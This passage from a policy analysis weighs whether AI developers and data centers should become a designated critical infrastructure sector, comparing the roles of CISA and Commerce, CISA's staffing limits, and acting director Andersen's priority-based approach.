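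A lead agency is the only thing developers would gain from a new sector that they can't already get, so a long dispute over which agency should lead would delay the main benefit. The choice would also affect the quality of help developers received. Commerce knows the developers best but has little experience of protecting buildings or responding to intrusions. CISA has that experience but is short of staff. A developer might do better with a well-funded agency that had to learn the work than with an experienced one that had too few staff to respond.

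### What an agency does with a new sector

Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management center, told CyberScoop that he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators to become critical infrastructure eventually. He thinks CISA could lead the sector, but he doubts that copying the existing model would be enough. He said the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

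Elections illustrate his point. The subsector had active councils and a fast-growing information-sharing center by 2019, then lost much of its federal support in 2025, although its designation had not changed. The communications sector has had its status for much longer, but GAO found in 2021 that CISA had not assessed how well its support for the sector worked. GAO's recommendation on this was still open in April 2026, according to Montgomery. Two sectors with the same formal rights can get very different service, which the table can't show.

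Two security specialists made a similar argument to ClearanceJobs after a House hearing on whether to designate data centers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said Washington tends to name something critical "without building the machinery needed to protect it", and that a label matters only if it comes with practical coordination. Doc McConnell of Finite State wanted any designation to include clear goals and resource commitments from both government and companies.

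They don't oppose designation in principle. Krell thought a separate data center sector could help if it made clear who was responsible and what would happen during a major incident. That fits the table, where the new sector adds an agency but leaves the amount of help unchanged. If CISA had 400 penetration tests to give out each year, a new sector might move some from water utilities to AI companies without increasing the total.

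The American Security Project proposes a data center sector and also asks for more money and staff for CISA. Montgomery wants Congress to order an assessment of how many people CISA needs to carry out its duties. He says Congress already required one in a 2021 law but never received it. Both proposals would add more capacity than a designation alone, and they would also help the existing sectors.

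### The view from CISA

The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, is less interested in sectors. Under his approach, CISA would concentrate on the systems whose failure would do the most harm, whatever their industry. He told an airport security conference that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", and gave communications networks and data centers as examples. He described AI itself as something that critical infrastructure makes possible, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

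CISA's chief told a conference in Washington in September 2026 that the government can't protect every system equally, so it has to put its limited resources where failure would have the worst consequences, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. At the time, at least 250 prospective employees had tentative offers but were still waiting for clearances or other final steps.

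This approach is much closer to the priority list than to a new sector, and it places as little emphasis as the list does on the theft of model weights.

Andersen also played down lead agencies in March, saying that the agency with the best relationship with a company should take charge even if another agency formally leads its sector, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. A developer that works well with the NSA or the FBI could benefit from this approach today. The approach would also make designating a new sector less valuable, because companies could largely bypass the lead agency they were assigned.

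But relying on relationships favors companies that already have them, such as the largest developers. A smaller company with an important model may not know whom to call, and a lead agency would at least be responsible for the whole sector. Andersen himself complained that agencies had all rushed to Guam after Chinese hackers attacked infrastructure there, "like kids chasing a soccer ball". Clear leadership is one way to prevent an uncoordinated response like that.

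His approach may not last, because President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to run CISA. At his confirmation hearing on November 19, LoSapio declined to say whether he would ask for a larger or smaller budget. He said he would first study the agency's gaps and return to Congress if CISA needed more money.
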